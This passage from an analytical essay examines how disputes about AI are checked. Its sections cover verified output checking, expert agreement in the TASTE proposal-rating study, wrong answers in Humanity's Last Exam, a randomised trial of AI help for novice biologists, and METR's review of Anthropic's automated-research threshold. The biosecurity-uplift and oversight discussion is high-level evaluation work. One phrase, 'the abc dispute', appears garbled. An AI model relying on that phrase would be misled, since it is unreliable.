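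Producing the proof is also hard. This is much less of an obstacle for ordinary software now that AI agents can verify over a hundred libraries in one project. But the results on Signal and the open-source libraries concern conventional code, and do not establish how a large neural network will behave. Developers can partly avoid this problem by checking each of the system's outputs before acting on it. For example, an AI system that controls a power plant could submit every planned action with a proof that the action keeps the temperature within limits, and a small verified program could block any action that lacks a proof. This guarantees nothing about outputs for which nobody has written a specification.

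Work on world models has advanced more slowly than work on verifiers. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) calls for systems that learn formally analysable models of their surroundings. It cites encouraging partial results, including learned models whose deviation from the environment can be measured and a training method that guarantees safe improvements to an agent's behaviour. In October 2026 Yu was still asking for measurements that connect a learned model's behaviour to safety in actual use.

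## Expert judgements about AI that have no formal statement

Many disputes about AI do not meet the three conditions for a formal check, usually because the parties cannot agree on a statement for a kernel to test. They can still check further by asking more experts, giving the same experts more time, running an experiment, or letting outsiders see private data. Researchers tried these remedies in four disputes in 2025 and 2026, with very uneven results.

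### Judging research proposals

AI companies hope that models will take over part of the research on making AI safe. Such a model has to tell promising research ideas from poor ones, and nobody has an objective measure of that. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured agreement with human experts instead. Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, wrote 135 research proposals in answer to 45 questions. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5. Four of them scored each proposal, first alone and then again after discussing it in pairs.

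The researchers had 90 minutes for fifteen proposals, or six minutes each, followed by an hour of discussion. The whole exercise took about 90 hours of expert time.

In the first scores, when one researcher preferred one of two proposals, the researchers in the other discussion pair agreed 53 percent of the time, against 50 percent expected by chance. After discussion, agreement across all judgements was 49 percent. It reached 68 percent only when a researcher reported strong confidence after the discussion, which happened in fewer than one comparison in five. Baig and colleagues then kept the pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points, and limited how often any proposal could appear. They estimate that experts agree with the labels on the remaining 92 pairs 77 percent of the time. A more usual measure, which covers only 50 of the pairs, gives 83 percent.

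The extra checking therefore did more to identify the easy comparisons than to settle the hard ones. Transcripts of the discussions suggest why. In 32 percent of disagreements, one researcher had misread the proposal or did not know the earlier work, or both found the text confusing. More time would fix most of those. In another 23 percent, the researchers disagreed about what would happen, such as whether a technique would still work in a new setting, which an experiment could in principle settle. But in 21 percent, they weighted importance, novelty and the chance of success differently, which more checking will not change.

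The best AI model, Claude Fable 5, matched the expert labels 60 percent of the time. The other eighteen models did no better than guessing might. With only 92 pairs, a model that guesses has a 95 percent chance of scoring between about 40 and 60 percent. If all nineteen models guessed, the chance that at least one would reach 60 percent is more than one in three. Fable 5 probably did more than guess, because its score rose from 48 to 60 percent as it used more computation per answer, and rose by the same amount in a second version of the test.

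Fable 5 was right on 69 percent of the 74 pairs in which the two proposals answered different questions, which implies that it was right on only about four of the other eighteen. The instructions told both human raters and models not to dwell on how well a proposal answered its question, but the models gave this too much weight anyway. When Baig and colleagues hid the question, the models' scores on those eighteen pairs rose by 17 points. Some of the gap between models and experts therefore comes from different standards, which doesn't necessarily mean that the models judge research badly.

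Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol were among the leaders on broad tests of AI agents, yet both scored near chance at matching the raters' preferences. The lowest score of any model was about 41 percent. A score below chance can be bad luck, or it can mean that a model consistently prefers what the raters disliked. The labels record the raters' preferences, not how the research turned out, so they cannot be used to tell whether the model or the raters were right.

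### What a Flyspeck-sized budget would buy

Flyspeck took about 20 person-years, or 40,000 hours. As an illustration, if three experts spent nine hours each on an item, or 27 hours in total, the same labour could produce expert judgements on about 1,480 items. With five experts per item, it could cover about 890.

If each expert has a 77 percent chance of being right about an item, the TASTE figure, and the experts' errors are independent, then all three are right with probability 0.77³, or about 0.46. Exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.77² × 0.23, or about 0.41. A majority of three is therefore right about 87 percent of the time, so about 200 of the 1,480 items with three experts would get the wrong verdict, and nobody would know which ones. A majority of five would be right about 92 percent of the time. Reaching the 99 percent that the Kepler referees reported would take seventeen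 experts per item, and the budget would then cover only 260 items.

These numbers come from using agreement rates as if they were accuracy rates. Two equally reliable experts agree when both are right or both are wrong, so 77 percent agreement would mean that each is right about 87 percent of the time. The initial 53 percent agreement in TASTE would mean that each is right about 62 percent of the time, and a majority of five such experts is right only about 72 percent of the time. The lower agreement rate is the better guide to an unresolved dispute, since people seldom argue for long over easy cases.

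Independence is the more doubtful assumption. Experts in a field read the same papers and often train in the same places, so they can share a mistake. If each expert is still right 77 percent of the time overall, but all of them hold the same false belief on 15 percent of the items, then each would be right about 91 percent of the time on the remaining items.

| Experts per item | Majority right, independent errors | Majority right, shared blind spot |
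|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77% | 77% |
| 3 | 87% | 83% |
| 5 | 92% | 84% |
| 17 | 99% | 85% |

In the last column, adding experts never raises the figure above 85 percent. The experts all agree on every item in the blind spot, so their wrong verdicts look like the safest ones. The money for a tenth expert would be better spent on someone from a different background or on a different kind of evidence.

### Wrong answers in a test of expert knowledge

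*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) is a set of 2,500 very hard questions collected from subject experts to measure what AI systems know. In 2025 FutureHouse, which builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, examined the text-only chemistry and biology questions. Its experts, with some help from AI, found that peer-reviewed research directly contradicted the official answers to 29 percent of them (±3.7 points).

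One question asked which noble gas made up the smallest share of terrestrial matter in 2002. The official answer was oganesson, an artificial element of which physicists have made only a few atoms. FutureHouse objected that oganesson is probably not a gas and that scientists do not count it as terrestrial matter. The answer to an apparently factual question can therefore depend on unwritten definitions, in this case of "gas" and "terrestrial matter".

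According to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, the original reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to check its accuracy in full. FutureHouse put more of the blame on the incentives. The organisers wanted questions that leading AI models could not answer, and a question with a wrong official answer passes that filter easily. Suppose experts submit 1,000 questions, of which 50 have a wrong official answer, and the models get 800 of the 950 sound questions right. The filter removes those 800 and keeps the other 150 sound questions and all 50 faulty ones, so the error rate rises from 5 percent in the experts' submissions to 25 percent in the finished test.

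The revised version of "Humanity's Last Exam" reports new checks made in response. It puts the error rate at 18 percent on a subset of questions that centres on health, or 25 percent if a single dissenting expert is enough to flag a question, a rule it describes as close to FutureHouse's method.

Much of the remaining disagreement is thus about whether one reviewer's objection is enough to reject an answer or a majority must object. If each of three reviewers wrongly objects to a sound answer 5 percent of the time, the first rule will reject about 14 percent of sound answers and the second fewer than 1 percent. But a majority can also outvote the one specialist who knows that an answer is wrong. A model that answered every question correctly would score about 82 percent on such questions if the authors are right, and 71 percent if FutureHouse is.

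The audit advanced the argument much further than the discussions in TASTE did, because reviewers could compare each answer with published research. Both sides now accept that a substantial share of the answers are wrong, and FutureHouse has vetted and released a smaller set of questions. At the 27 hours per question budgeted above, all 2,500 questions would take 67,500 hours, or nearly 34 person-years, which is more than Flyspeck took.

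### A laboratory trial

When experts disagree about what will happen, an experiment may be more useful than another opinion. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94 percent of virology experts on written troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to a post from METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Some people took this as a sign that AI could help an untrained person do dangerous laboratory work. Others doubted that good written answers would give someone practical laboratory skills.

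The nonprofit Active Site ran a randomised trial with 153 novices between June and August 2025, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). One group could use only the internet, and the other could also use the leading AI models of the time. Both groups had eight weeks for a series of laboratory tasks. The researchers registered their plan in advance, and the investigators did not know who had AI.

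In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 5.2 percent of participants with AI completed the whole series, compared with 6.6 percent of those without it. Those percentages represent four and five people, in groups of nearly equal size. The P value was 0.759, so if AI made no difference, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about three times in four.

So few people finished that the trial could have detected only a very large effect. By a standard test, the AI group would have needed about 13 or 14 successes, nearly three times as many as the other group, for the difference to be significant. The result is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn most novices into competent laboratory workers, but much weaker evidence about whether the models helped a little.

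There are signs that they did. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* reports that the AI group did better at 16 of 17 steps. If the steps were independent and AI were useless, a result this favourable to AI would occur in about one in 7,000 trials. But the same people attempted every step, so a group that happened to include a few extra capable people would do better at most steps. The 17 results are therefore much weaker evidence than 17 independent ones would be, just as agreement among 17 experts is weaker evidence when they share a blind spot. The trial's statistical model gave a probability of 81 to 96 percent, depending on the task, that AI helped people get further.

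People who accept all these numbers still disagree about the danger. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found that novices with AI did better on computer-based tasks than novices with only the internet, and sometimes better than experts. A sceptic can answer that the bench trial is closer to the real threat. Others think novices are the wrong people to study, since AI may help trained scientists sooner and more. The models in the bench trial were also out of date by the time the results appeared.

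In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of prediction), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the outcome of a laboratory exercise, and later asked how the results had changed their view of the risk. Neither side of the abc dispute has committed itself in advance like this. A recorded forecast makes it harder to explain away an unwelcome result, although each forecaster still has to judge how much a laboratory exercise reveals about a real attack.

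### Access to a company's private data

Anthropic has a safety threshold that looks almost like a formal specification. According to Cotra (2026), *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the company will have reached it if it observes or expects overall progress in its models' abilities at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. The increase must also plausibly come from AI automating that research. The factor of two is exact, but there is no agreed way to measure "overall progress".

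Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, included an updated threshold for automated research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that Anthropic stated in the public version that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR read a private version in which Anthropic was less certain. Anthropic's central estimate there was just below two, which it thought more likely too high than too low, but it also considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had by mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed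 the threshold.

METR (2026) reviewed the February risk report and agreed that the risk was very low, but found the report's evidence inadequate. The company had relied on a small survey of its staff and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR based its agreement on other evidence, including its own tests of the model. This was the second time it had gone beyond the published case.

For the November assessment, Anthropic gave METR far more access. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people worked on it from 12 August to 29 October and interviewed about fifteen staff members. At 40 hours a week, that is about 1,100 hours, less than 3 percent of Flyspeck's labour. METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models.

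Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main public evidence is an index that combines many benchmarks. It has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 (confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), but other reasonable ways to build the index give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3.

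The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other developers. METR offers two possible explanations. One is that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. The other is that the index understated Anthropic's earlier progress. Suppose the company's models now gain 19 points a year. The speed-up is 1.9 if they gained 10 points a year before, but 1.4 if they actually gained 13.5.

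Data on models that Anthropic had not released changed people's minds. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. Someone looking only at the public models could argue that progress had jumped once and then returned to its old rate. The unreleased models made a lasting change look more likely but did not prove it, and METR reports that much of the private evidence has several plausible readings.

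Private evidence can also mislead. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated that the best internal model made them about twelve times faster at their own work. METR gave these estimates little weight, and simple arithmetic supports its caution. If a better model takes 100 days, half spent on staff work and half on waiting for training runs, making the staff twelve times faster cuts the total to about 54 days, a speed-up of only 1.85. METR's estimate that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the acceleration is also subjective, and the staff had no consensus on that share.

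Readers outside Anthropic cannot weigh most of this. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR explains that it shared its main conclusions freely but that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence it had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check, but argued that the details could show other companies how to go faster.

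Reports also tend to drop the qualifications. AP (2026) reported in its opening sentence that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier, but left out the restriction to well-specified tasks. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, kept the restriction and noted that nobody knows how well the finding carries over to more complex work.

Positions on whether Anthropic has met the threshold have converged somewhat. Cotra, who works at METR but saw only the public version of the assessment, concluded from it that Anthropic had already crossed the line. In early November Anthropic wrote that it might cross it imminently. Anthropic then stated in its amended securities filing of 10 November that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones. The dispute over what has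 been observed in current models is therefore still open, but it no longer decides whether the threshold applies.

### Which results outsiders can re-run

In Flyspeck, every lemma that the kernel accepted stayed proved, and anyone with about 5,000 processor hours can repeat the largest calculation. The Humanity's Last Exam audit comes closest to this. Anyone can inspect the questions and official answers and compare them with the literature, and a correction helps every later user of the test. But each re-check needs an expert to read and judge again, and the literature can be wrong too.

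TASTE allows only part of this. Baig and colleagues share the labels with safety researchers on request, so others can test new models against them. This repeats the scoring, but it also repeats any mistake the ten raters made, much as a second run of Hales's programs would have repeated any mistake in them. Asking ten different researchers for their judgements would test the labels better, and it would take only about 90 hours of their time.

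Another team could repeat the laboratory trial, though with today's models it would be a different experiment. Researchers can still pool results across trials. If 6.6 percent of novices succeed without AI and AI doubles that share, a trial needs roughly 640 participants to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. That is about four times as many as Active Site recruited, so pooling its results with three more trials of the same size could settle whether AI has an effect that large, provided the models and tasks stayed comparable.

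METR's assessment has the least that outsiders can check. They can recompute the index for released models, but they cannot repeat the interviews or examine the redacted data. Mowshowitz wants the US Congress to subpoena the full report, a suggestion he credits to the journalist Kelsey Piper. A second group of readers might catch a mistake in METR's reasoning, but they would have the same numbers, which Anthropic supplied.
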